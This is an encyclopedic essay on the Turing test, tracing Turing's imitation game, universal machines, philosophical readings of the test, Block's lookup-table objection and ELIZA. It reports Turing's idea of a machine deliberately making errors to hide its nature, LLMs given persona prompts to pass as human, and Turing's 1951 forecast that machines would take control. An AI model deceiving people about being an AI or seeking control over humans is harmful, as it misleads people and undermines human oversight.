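# The Turing test as a measure of intelligence, and the social and political effects of machines that imitate people

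## The imitation game and the terms used

The Turing test is a way to judge whether a machine is intelligent by seeing whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950. For decades, the programs entered in the test did badly. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen found that some AI systems now pass, at least in conversations of five to fifteen minutes.

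### The game of 1950

Turing opened his paper with the question "Can machines think?" but immediately replaced it with a game. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he thought absurd.

In its original form, the game has three human players and no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and knows them only as X and Y. C questions both and must then say which is the man and which is the woman. A tries to make C answer wrongly. If C asks about the length of X's hair, and X is the man, he might reply that it is shingled, a short women's cut of the time, with the longest strands about nine inches. B tries to help C, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add that she is the woman and that C should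 not listen to the other player, but this doesn't help her because the man can say the same. The answers are typed, ideally over a teleprinter, so that C cannot judge by tone of voice.

Turing then put a machine in A's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man and a woman play. He substituted this question for his original one. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 edition, points out that the game with a man and a woman sets the standard for scoring the machine. If, for example, men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine would do well enough by also fooling the interrogator in about 30 out of 100.

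On a literal reading, the machine takes the role of a man pretending to be a woman, and some commentators think Turing meant exactly that. Copeland doubts it. Later in the paper Turing gives part B to a man, and in a radio discussion two years afterwards he said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Most people who have run the test since have used one machine and one human of either sex, each trying to convince the interrogator that it is the human. "Turing test" usually refers to this version. "Imitation game" covers any game in which an interrogator questions two hidden players by text and must say which is real and which is the imitator. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and the term is still used. Passing generally means being taken for a member of a group one does not belong to, so a machine passes when interrogators take it for a human.

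Turing wanted typing to hide the witness's body as well as its voice, because he saw no more reason to penalise a machine for its looks than to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. Typed questions can still cover almost any subject. His examples ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a chess endgame. The witness spends about thirty seconds on the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing doesn't comment on the error there, but he explains some pages later that a machine built for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. The only thing the interrogator may not do is demand a practical demonstration, so a witness can claim to be strong without having to prove it.

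It also matters that the interrogator knows one witness is a machine and is trying to identify it, while the other witness is a person trying to be recognized as human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes this point in reply to the objection that crude programs have fooled casual users for long periods. Those users were not looking for a machine and had no human to compare it with.

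### The criterion and the forecast

In his paper, Turing gives a criterion for thinking and predicts when machines would reach a certain level of skill at the imitation game. Later writers have often failed to distinguish the criterion from the prediction.

By Turing's criterion, a machine that plays the game satisfactorily counts as thinking, but failing does not show that a machine can't think. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose because its thinking was so unlike a person's. Similarly, if a man tried to pass as a machine, his slow arithmetic would quickly give him away. Copeland compares the criterion to unaided breathing, since anyone who breathes unaided is alive, but some living people need help to breathe. The criterion is therefore not a definition of thinking, and Turing explicitly rejected that reading. In IEEE Spectrum's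 *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes him as saying on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

Turing expected that in about fifty years, or by roughly 2000, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes of questioning. He thought this would take storage of about a billion binary digits, roughly six thousand times the capacity of the Manchester computer he was then writing about. He also believed that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

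The 70 per cent figure is part of Turing's forecast for the year 2000, not a pass mark for the test. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, only the forecast fixes the percentage, the length of the conversation and the number of exchanges, and the test allows all three to vary. Turing could therefore have been badly wrong about the year 2000 and still have proposed a good test. This confusion reached the public in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition and was reported to have passed. The trial was too small to show how an average interrogator would fare, and fooling a third of the judges would satisfy Turing's own scoring rule only if a human impostor did no better.

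When the mathematician Max Newman asked Turing in the 1952 broadcast about a test with "no questions barred", Turing answered that it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood any chance. This may be consistent with his earlier prediction, which was for a five-minute test in which the interrogator could still be right seven times in ten, or he may have grown more cautious.

### One witness or two

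Turing described more than one version of the game. In his 1950 paper, he noted that the game without player B was already used as the *viva voce*, an oral examination that tests whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. In the 1952 BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, which must judge many times and sometimes questions a real man instead of a machine. Researchers now call the game with one witness a two-party test and the game with two witnesses a three-party test.

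In a two-party test the interrogator talks to a single witness and answers "human" or "machine". The rules don't fix how often either answer should come up, so an interrogator who says "human" every time gives any program a perfect score. A machine's score therefore means little without the score of real people questioned by the same interrogators. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* reports that interrogators in a two-party test judged GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, to be human 54 per cent of the time. That figure is consistent with good detection, if the interrogators judged nearly all the real people human, or with no detection, if they judged real people human equally often.

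In a three-party test, the interrogator sees two conversations side by side, knows that exactly one of them is with a human, and has to pick it. An interrogator who cannot tell the witnesses apart will pick the machine in half the games on average, so chance is 50 per cent. Jones and Bergen define a machine's win rate as the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human. If the win rate is 20 per cent, interrogators are right 80 per cent of the time. If it is above 50 per cent, they choose the machine more often than the actual person. In these terms, Turing forecast a win rate of at least 30 per cent, and at 30 per cent interrogators would still pick the human in most games.

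Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for machines. The interrogator can compare the machine with a person who is present at the same time, whereas a two-party interrogator has only a mental picture of how people talk. The interrogator also cannot go wrong by assuming that nearly every witness is human, or that hardly any are. However, bored interrogators who click at random will also produce 50 per cent. Experimenters guard against this by including a program that an attentive interrogator ought to recognise as a machine. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules.

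In the 1950 paper, Turing did not specify whether the interrogators should be laypeople or experts, how much the players should know about one another, or whether anyone should be rewarded for getting it right, leaving these choices to whoever runs the test. In the 1952 broadcast, he said that the jury should not be experts on machines. Five minutes became the usual length because it appears in his forecast.

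### Imitation, emulation and simulation

Ordinary speech uses these three words almost interchangeably. An old games console shows how they differ.

A plastic case shaped like a game console, with a film of a game playing on the screen, is an imitation. It resembles the console in the respects an onlooker happens to check, but it fails once somebody picks up the controller. A model of how the console's circuits heat up is a simulation, which is useful for studying the console, though nobody can play a game on it. An emulator is a program that runs the console's own games on a different computer, as TechTerms describes for the Super Nintendo. Pressing the same buttons in the same game produces the same results. The international standard for computing vocabulary, quoted in the Estonian glossary AKIT's entry for *emulate*, requires the imitating system to accept the same data, execute the same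 programs and achieve the same results. Computers can emulate one another because they are universal machines, able to do what any other computing machine does once they have its description.

The online computing dictionary FOLDOC's *emulation* distinguishes the terms by purpose. An emulation is used to replace a system, and a simulation to analyse it and make predictions about it. This distinction is hard to maintain for people, because a good enough copy of how somebody responds can both answer in that person's place and predict their answers. Emulating a person therefore means reproducing their responses across a wide range of inputs, closely enough to stand in for them or predict them. It cannot mean producing identical output, as it does for the console, since people do not give the same answer twice. Emulation is broader than imitation. In a Turing test, interrogators observe a period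 of imitation, and how much emulation it involves depends partly on how wide a range of questions they ask.

### Language models and persona prompts

The machines that now do well in the test are large language models, AI systems that developers train on very large amounts of text. PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* describes them as learning the statistical patterns of language to predict the next word. To write a reply, a model estimates which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers also train the model further on feedback about its output.

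A prompt is text that an operator gives the model to steer its replies. In a Turing test, the model generates each message from the prompt and the conversation so far. A persona prompt specifies the human character it should play. Jones and Bergen used one that described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and writes in slang. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), includes the wording, which makes the character nineteen years old and adds style rules. For comparison, they gave some models a simpler prompt, which stated that a Turing test was about to begin and that the goal was to convince the interrogator. Both prompts also included the rules of the game and some recent news, so that a question about current events would not immediately expose the model.

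Jones and Bergen point out that a model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it is an AI system. The choice of prompt made a large difference to their results, so a win rate describes a model and its instructions together.

### Two questions

One question the game raises, and the one Turing intended, is whether the ability to emulate people broadly is a good measure of intelligence.

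The other question is how machines' ability to emulate people changes relations between the two. It would arise even if the machines were not intelligent in any sense a philosopher would accept. Emulation can change these relations through prediction, replacement and standing.

Prediction matters most clearly in bargaining. A seller with a good model of how a particular buyer responds can test prices on the model and learn roughly the most the buyer would pay before they speak. Replacement concerns whether a person is still needed. An employer who can get a clerk's replies from a machine has less reason to accept the clerk's terms. Jones and Bergen describe the Turing test as, at its core, a measure of "substitutability", or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

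Standing is recognition as someone whose claims, promises and interests count. People mostly grant it to one another without examining how the other person thinks. Turing wrote of "the polite convention that everyone thinks", which saves people from arguing over whether each person they meet does. People may grant standing to a machine that talks as they do, refuse it, or grant it by mistake because they do not know it is a machine.

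These effects can occur separately. A machine can predict the behavior of people who never talk to it, and a customer can be content with answers they know come from a machine.

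## How Turing moved from the universal machine to a test of intelligence

Fourteen years before he described the imitation game, Turing worked out what it takes for one machine to imitate another. In *On Computable Numbers* (1936), he proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement in a certain formal language, whether the statement is provable. To do so, he had to define exactly what a mechanical procedure is, and he invented imaginary machines for this, including one that could do the work of all the others.

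### One machine that can do the work of any other

The machines Turing described in 1936 are very simple. As Copeland explains in *The Essential Turing* (2004), each has an endless tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner can print a symbol, erase one, or move one square left or right. It is always in one of a fixed number of states, which work like the positions of a dial and give it a small memory. For each state and each symbol the scanner might read, a table of instructions gives an action and the next state.

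Turing's first example has four lines and prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever, with a blank square after each digit. Leaving out one of the two blanks shortens it to three lines:

| State | Symbol found | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | blank | print 0, move right | b |
| b | blank | print 1, move right | c |
| c | blank | move right | a |

The machine starts in state a on a blank tape. It prints 0, moves right and changes to state b. It then prints 1, moves right and changes to state c. Finally, it skips a square and returns to state a. The tape fills with 01, a gap, 01, a gap, and so on.

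This table is also a piece of text. Suppose each line lists the state, the symbol found, the symbol left behind, the move and the next state, with a hyphen for a blank. The whole table then becomes:

`a-0Rb b-1Rc c--Ra`

Anyone can write these fifteen characters on a tape, as data like any other. (Turing also turned each table into a single whole number.) A different machine, with a longer table of its own, can then read the tape. Beside the description, this machine keeps a record of what the 01 machine would have on its tape, which square it would be scanning and what state it would be in. At the start, the record shows state a and a blank square. The machine searches the description for the group that begins "a-", finds "a-0Rb", and applies the rest to the record by writing 0, moving its marker one square to the right and changing a to b. Then it looks up "b-" and continues in the same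 way. It produces the same digits as the 01 machine, but more slowly, because it has to search the description at every step.

If someone replaces the fifteen characters with the description of a machine that multiplies, the copying machine will multiply without any change to its own table. This copying machine is Turing's universal machine. Copeland traces the modern computer back to it because a computer also stores its instructions in memory as coded data and can do a different task when given new instructions.

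Turing proved that even the universal machine has limits. However long it runs, no machine of this kind can answer certain precisely stated questions, including some about what other machines will eventually do.

### From copying machines to conversation

In 1950 Turing applied the same reasoning to electronic computers, and then to people. He began with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless somebody holds it with a lever, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. Two tables describe the wheel completely. One gives the next position for each combination of current position and lever setting, and the other shows in which position the lamp is on. Turing conceded that nothing in nature is strictly discrete, but a light switch is close enough that we can treat it as either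 on or off.

Anyone who has the tables can work out what the wheel will do next, and so can a digital computer. If the computer works fast enough to give each result at the moment the wheel would have shown it, it mimics the wheel. Turing imagined an imitation game with the original machine as B and the computer as A, and concluded that the interrogator could not tell them apart if the computer had enough storage and speed and a new program for each machine it copied. He could therefore restate his question about machines in general as whether one computer, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, could play A's part satisfactorily with a man as B.

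Turing (1950) accepted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, because a small error about the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell can make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. But he argued that an interrogator could not use this fact to tell a machine from a person. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuously varying quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers, but if asked for the value of π, it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, picking 3.14 about 55 per cent of the time. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

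This example lowers the standard from identical output to the right sort of output with the right frequencies, the only standard that makes sense for people. Turing held the same view of the brain. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter from about June 1951 in which Turing told the computer pioneer Beatrice Worsley that a large and fast enough computer could "calculate random samples" of a brain's behaviour, as long as chance processes describe what is known about nerve cells.

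Turing also thought that questions and answers could bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". Because the interrogator chooses the subject, the machine's builders cannot prepare it for one field and neglect the rest. In one of his imagined examinations, the witness has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness replies that it would not scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick, the Dickens character, would hardly mind. The witness answers that people who speak of a winter's day mean a typical one. These answers require knowledge of metre, manners, Dickens and the ordinary sense of a phrase.

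A machine that answered such questions well would have shown breadth, which people in 1950 had good reason to think machines lacked. Turing noted that they had seen thousands of machines, nearly all of which did one narrow job and were useless for anything slightly different. He attributed this to small storage more than to the nature of machines, and he treated the complaint that a machine cannot have "much diversity of behaviour" as another way of saying that it cannot have much storage. He never formally argued that good conversation demonstrates breadth. That inference depends on interrogators asking about a wide range of subjects, since one who asks only about the weather tests only the machine's ability to discuss it.

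### What universality leaves open

Universality guarantees that a computer can run any program that fits in its memory, but not that a program for talking like a person would fit, or that anyone could find it. The wheel's tables are easy to write down, but nobody has such a table for a person.

Observing a person's answers may not be enough to build a machine that imitates them. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to an untried number. He used the example against people who held that human behaviour follows no laws because nobody had found any. It also implies that a record of someone's answers does not always contain enough information to imitate them, although people are presumably more regular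 than a program Turing chose for being hard to predict.

Turing acknowledged this gap, writing in 1950 that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his view. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), a talk on BBC radio, he argued that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, any digital computer can deserve it too. But he compared programming a computer to behave like a brain with writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island. The writer would not have enough paper or know what to write on it. He similarly told Worsley that people might one day have enough capacity but "just won't find an appropriate programme".

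Turing expected storage to be the smaller problem. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from ten billion binary digits to a million billion, and he leaned towards the lower end. He thought the brain used most of this capacity to keep visual impressions and only a very small part for the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the imitation game took more than a billion digits, at least against a blind man. That was half his figure for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Engineers could already have built a store of ten million digits. He did not expect speed to be a problem, because the parts of a computer that he compared to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells.

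Turing thought the game would need a program of roughly a billion digits. He produced about a thousand digits a day, so about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away. He wanted a faster method, and proposed to build a machine like a child's mind and educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that programmers could write the starting program fairly easily. Educating the machine might then take about as much work as educating a human child.

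Turing did not expect anyone to get the child machine right the first time, so he suggested that an experimenter build one, try to teach it, change it, and see whether the new version learned better. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to go faster because an experimenter who finds a weakness can often think of a remedy. The teacher could punish the machine to make it less likely to repeat what it had just done, or reward it to make repetition more likely. But the amount of information a pupil can get from rewards and punishments is limited by how many it receives, so Turing also wanted to give the machine orders in a language. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

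Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and recommended some randomness in the search. For example, to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits, someone could start at 51 and work upwards, or try numbers at random until one fits (81 does). Working upwards can mean searching a long stretch with no solutions, so random trials are probably better when there are many solutions, as he thought there were for learning. He also warned that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the pupil.

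Turing's plan replaces writing the program with searching for it, and only a trial can show whether the search will succeed. He thought the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and then playing the game. Developers eventually trained programs that play the game well, but the training is little like the schooling he described, since language models learn mostly from far more text than any child could read.

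### Chess and the eye of the observer

Turing had tried a smaller version of the game before 1950. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory in London, he described a "paper machine", a person who does a computer's work by hand, following written rules with pencil and paper. The experiment needs three people. A and C are rather poor chess players. B operates a paper machine that plays chess, and should be good at both mathematics and chess so that the moves don't take too long. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine. Turing wrote that C might find it quite difficult to tell which opponent it was, and that he had done an experiment of roughly this kind.

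Turing chose chess for practical reasons. In the same report he named the learning of languages as the most impressive field for a machine, but thought it depended too much on sense organs and movement. The chess game therefore has hidden players and a puzzled judge, but lacks the breadth of conversation.

The experiment comes at the end of a section headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept", where Turing argued that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. We are little tempted to see intelligence in an object if we can explain and predict what it does, or if it seems to follow no plan. Two people can therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them has found out its rules. Turing was writing about machines, but his reasoning would also apply to a person whose behaviour somebody else had learned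 to predict.

### Three readings of the test

Scholars disagree about what Turing intended the game to be. The oldest reading is that it defines thinking in terms of behaviour. John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, who helped to found AI research, wrote in the 1950s of "the Turing definition of thinking". According to Gonçalves, they liked that it did not appeal to consciousness or the ego, but worried that a machine could satisfy it by looking up ready-made answers in a suitable dictionary. This reading fits the test's design, since the interrogator sees only typed replies, but Turing denied giving a definition and said that a machine might think and still lose.

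Diane Proudfoot argues that the behavioural reading also fails to explain the rules. If Turing had wanted to measure behaviour, he could have given the machine a list of tasks, without a hidden human rival, a machine that deceives, or a score that counts the interrogator's mistakes. She bases her reading of the 1950 paper on the 1948 remark about emotional concepts. She thinks Turing understood intelligence much as some philosophers understand colour, when they hold that being yellow has to do with looking yellow to people with normal sight in ordinary light. In her version of the criterion, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world, in a game with no restrictions on the questions. Like Turing's own criterion, this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

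The philosopher Peter Millican replies that Turing may have used "emotional" to warn readers about prejudice, without making anyone's reaction part of the definition of intelligence. Gonçalves objects that if appearances determined whether a machine was intelligent, engineers would do better to build machines that deceive than machines that learn. Proudfoot answers that the rules of the test screen out individual bias. For example, an interrogator who tends to see a mind everywhere will see one in both witnesses, which won't help tell them apart.

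Turing's 1948 text supports her view well, since he wrote that the observer's state of mind matters as much as the object. His 1950 game supports it less clearly, because the interrogator has to identify the human witness and is never asked to judge intelligence. A machine that gets a sum wrong on purpose looks more human because it seems less able.

Gonçalves reads the paper as a thought experiment that came out of a quarrel. He points out that Turing never fixed a single design. In different passages a man imitates a woman, a machine imitates a woman, a machine imitates another machine, and a machine imitates a man. Gonçalves compares this to a method the physicist Ernst Mach described, in which one varies the conditions of an imagined case step by step to see whether anything changes. Mach's example was a stone that falls from greater and greater heights. Nobody expects the earth to stop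 attracting it at some particular height, so eventually the moon can count as a falling stone. In the same way, Turing's variations lead from machines that imitate machines, which he had already proved possible, to machines that imitate people.

Turing disagreed with three scientists. Douglas Hartree, a physicist and computer pioneer, maintained that computers do only what their operators tell them to do. In 1949 he supported this with Ada Lovelace's comment from the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could not originate anything. Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher at Manchester, dismissed chess as evidence of intelligence because anyone can write down its rules. The Manchester neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing debated with Polanyi and Jefferson at seminars in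 Manchester in October and December 1949. He later marked passages of Jefferson's lecture in pencil, including one that quoted Descartes's point that a parrot only repeats what someone has taught it.

Gonçalves uses these disputes to explain features of the game that otherwise look arbitrary. Turing moved from chess to conversation because Polanyi had ruled out chess and Jefferson had named speech as the mark of human intelligence. Jefferson had also mocked mechanical tortoises built by the physiologist Grey Walter, saying that a real tortoise would soon find one a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate. He thought sex hormones caused behaviour that no machine could copy. In Gonçalves's account, Turing answered with a game in which an impostor has to imitate a woman without having a woman's body, alongside a real woman who corresponds to Jefferson's real tortoise.

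The evidence for the quarrel with Jefferson is good, because Turing quotes him in the paper and answers him by name. Hartree appears less as an opponent, since Turing quotes and agrees with his remark that Lovelace's words leave open whether a machine could learn. Gonçalves goes further and concludes that Turing did not mean the game as a practical experiment, and that nobody has yet run a real Turing test because a valid machine must not be specially prepared for it. Turing did say in 1951 that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". In the 1950 paper, however, he described a machine "programmed for playing the game" that makes arithmetical mistakes on purpose. Later in the paper he expected that a machine that had learned would make mistakes without any coaching, and he did not reconcile the two passages. He also specified a date,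 a type of interrogator, a time limit and a percentage, which would be unusual if he did not intend anyone to carry out the experiment.

### Intelligence as achieving goals

On all three readings, people remain part of the test, as the models for the machine and as its judges. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter left them out. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the definition as a formula:

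Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over all environments μ

Here π is the agent, which may be a person, a program or anything else that acts. An environment μ takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards by some computable rule. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine behave like the environment. An agent's intelligence is the sum of its expected total rewards in every environment, with simpler environments counting for more. Each extra digit in the shortest program halves the environment's weight.

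Suppose there were only two environments, with shortest programs of 3 and 5 digits. Their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. If an agent were expected to score 0.8 in the simpler one and 0.4 in the other, the agent's total would be 0.1 plus 0.0125, or 0.1125. The real sum runs over infinitely many environments. A Turing test can be run in an afternoon with some volunteers, but nobody can calculate this sum exactly, because no program can find K for every environment, a limit closely related to those Turing proved in 1936. The total also depends on which universal machine one chooses.

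The two approaches reward different abilities. Under the formula, a machine gains from seeming human or getting a sum wrong only in environments that reward it for doing so. The imitation game is one such environment, since the machine earns a reward whenever the interrogator picks it. But a program that reproduces a human interrogator would presumably be enormously long, so the game would add almost nothing to the total.

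An emulation is limited by the abilities of the person it copies. A perfect emulation of a poor chess player loses as often as the player does. Legg and Hutter's definition is therefore better for judging what a machine could accomplish by itself. It is much less useful for judging whether the machine can predict a particular tenant's reply to a rent increase or do a particular clerk's job, because those tasks depend more on how closely the machine copies the person.

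### Masters, servants and control

Turing was thinking about machines replacing workers before he proposed a test of intelligence. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the computer he was designing, he divided the people who would work with it into "masters" and "servants". The masters would write its instruction tables, while the servants would feed it cards, repair it and collect its data, in effect serving as its limbs.

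Turing expected the machine to take over both jobs in time. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. The masters would be at risk because once a technique becomes routine, someone can write an instruction table for it. Turing saw a real danger that they would resist by surrounding their work with mystery and answering dangerous suggestions in "well chosen gibberish". In his account, the masters have power because only they know how to do the work, and they lose that power once somebody writes the method down. He did not ask who would own the machine or collect the savings.

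In the same lecture he asked for "fair play" for machines. Mathematicians had argued that machines cannot be intelligent because, as his own 1936 result implied, there are questions that any given machine will never answer. Turing replied that a machine could be allowed to guess and sometimes be wrong, as human mathematicians are when they try out new methods. People would not excuse a machine for the kind of mistakes they forgive in a mathematician. "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent," he said. He also wanted machines to have contact with people so that they could adapt to human standards. Later writers have used the phrase "fair play" in arguments about how people ought to treat machines, but in 1947 Turing was asking for fair conditions in a test.

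By 1950 Turing was writing about the position of humanity as a whole. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he discussed the objection that the consequences of thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. He suspected that this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did not think the argument needed refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

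Turing discussed the consequences of thinking machines more directly in two radio talks the next year. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), given on a BBC discussion programme, he assumed that such machines were possible and asked what would follow. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, probably wrongly, since they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But machines would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to one another, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872 about a country that has destroyed its machines, fearing they would evolve to dominate people.

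In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast in May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep control of the machines by cutting the power at critical moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He said pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

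Turing joked a great deal, and his readers disagree about how seriously he meant his forecast that machines would take control. Copeland called such talk "comic-strip stuff" in 2004. Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people's fears, but with some seriousness. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire of intellectuals who were protecting their own standing. Turing's 1947 remarks support that reading, because he complained to an audience of mathematicians about masters who used gibberish in the same way. His jokes leave it unclear whether he believed the forecast. He said little about how cleverer machines would come to rule, except that they would be immortal and would converse with one another. He did not suggest that they would do it by passing as people. In 1947 he described machines gaining ground by learning to do what people do, and in 1951 by thinking better than people can.

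## Does imitating people show intelligence? Arguments and replies

Turing thought that a machine that plays the imitation game well should count as thinking, and that one that plays badly might still be thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2004), who collected the main papers on the test, notes that some critics find it too easy, because an unthinking machine could pass, while others find it too hard, because a thinking machine could fail. In this debate, "intelligent" means able to think at all, rather than clever.

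### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without any intelligence. He imagined that before the test, a huge team writes down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always makes sense. To keep that party's replies consistent, the team might give them all the personality of one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, the machine repeats the search with all three sentences, and so on.

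This machine would answer sensibly whatever the interrogator typed, but Block held that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man looks like a genius until somebody discovers his method. If such a machine is possible and has no intelligence, then sensible replies are not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces them also matters.

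The table of replies would be enormous. If the interrogator could choose among only ten remarks at each turn, the team would need ten replies for the first turn, a hundred for the second, and 111,110 in all for a conversation of five turns. Real interrogators can type anything, and an alphabet of 30 symbols gives 30^500, or about 10^738, different strings of 500 characters (a short paragraph). By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, but the machine needs a sensible reply to those too.

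Block estimated the number of possible conversations by counting only meaningful sentences. He assumed that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, which gives 10^1500 conversations. Storing only one reply to each possible remark would save space, but if fifty of the hundred sentences come from the interrogator, the table would still need about 10^750 entries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for fifty exchanges would need about 10^22,278 entries.

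Block thought the size of the table was irrelevant. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, and one conceivable exception refutes a claim about what a word means. His argument works well against that claim, but Turing denied that he was defining thinking. If passing the test is merely evidence of intelligence, we need to consider only machines that could really exist, and nobody could build the full table. A machine that passes a long and varied test must be working out its replies in some other way.

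Block pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. A machine that only had to do as well as most people might therefore pass a short test with a fairly small store of conversations and some conversational tricks. Longer tests with a wider range of questions are harder to pass this way, because every extra exchange multiplies the number of replies the machine would have to store.

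Some defenders of the test would add a condition that the machine must avoid this explosive growth. Block answered that they would then be agreeing with him, since the new condition concerns what happens inside the machine. Shieber describes one such proposal, in which Dowe and Hajek would require the program and its data to be small relative to its performance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Block's machine might have some low level of intelligence because it processes information, however inefficiently. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article replying to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That would support a purely behavioural test only if an interrogator could notice the fault in its behaviour, and Block designed the machine to always give sensible replies.

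### ELIZA and the willing judge

Block also used a much smaller example that really existed, the program ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words and ranks them. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if a user types "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA gives one of its replies about fathers. It also exchanges "you" and "I" to turn a user's statement into a question. When it finds no key word, it may return to an earlier remark about "my boyfriend" or use a stock line. Block describes a version of about two hundred lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private.

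The tendency to see a mind in a program is called the Eliza effect. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2026) compares it to the way viewers of a 1944 short film by the psychologists Heider and Simmel cannot help seeing moving triangles and circles as characters with motives. In one conversation, a user pretending to be Hamlet told the chatbot ELIZA that he had never thought of its last point before. The program had only repeated an earlier comment, and the user had read meaning into where it happened to appear in the conversation.

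If people see minds so easily, a judge's verdict may show more about the judge than about the machine. Turing's rules reduce this problem somewhat, because the interrogator is looking for a machine and can compare it with a real person. Block agreed that ELIZA rarely fools people for long if they set out to explore its abilities. But he expected that a more complex program with no more intelligence could fool almost any judge, and he thought it silly to make the nature of thought depend on how gullible people are.

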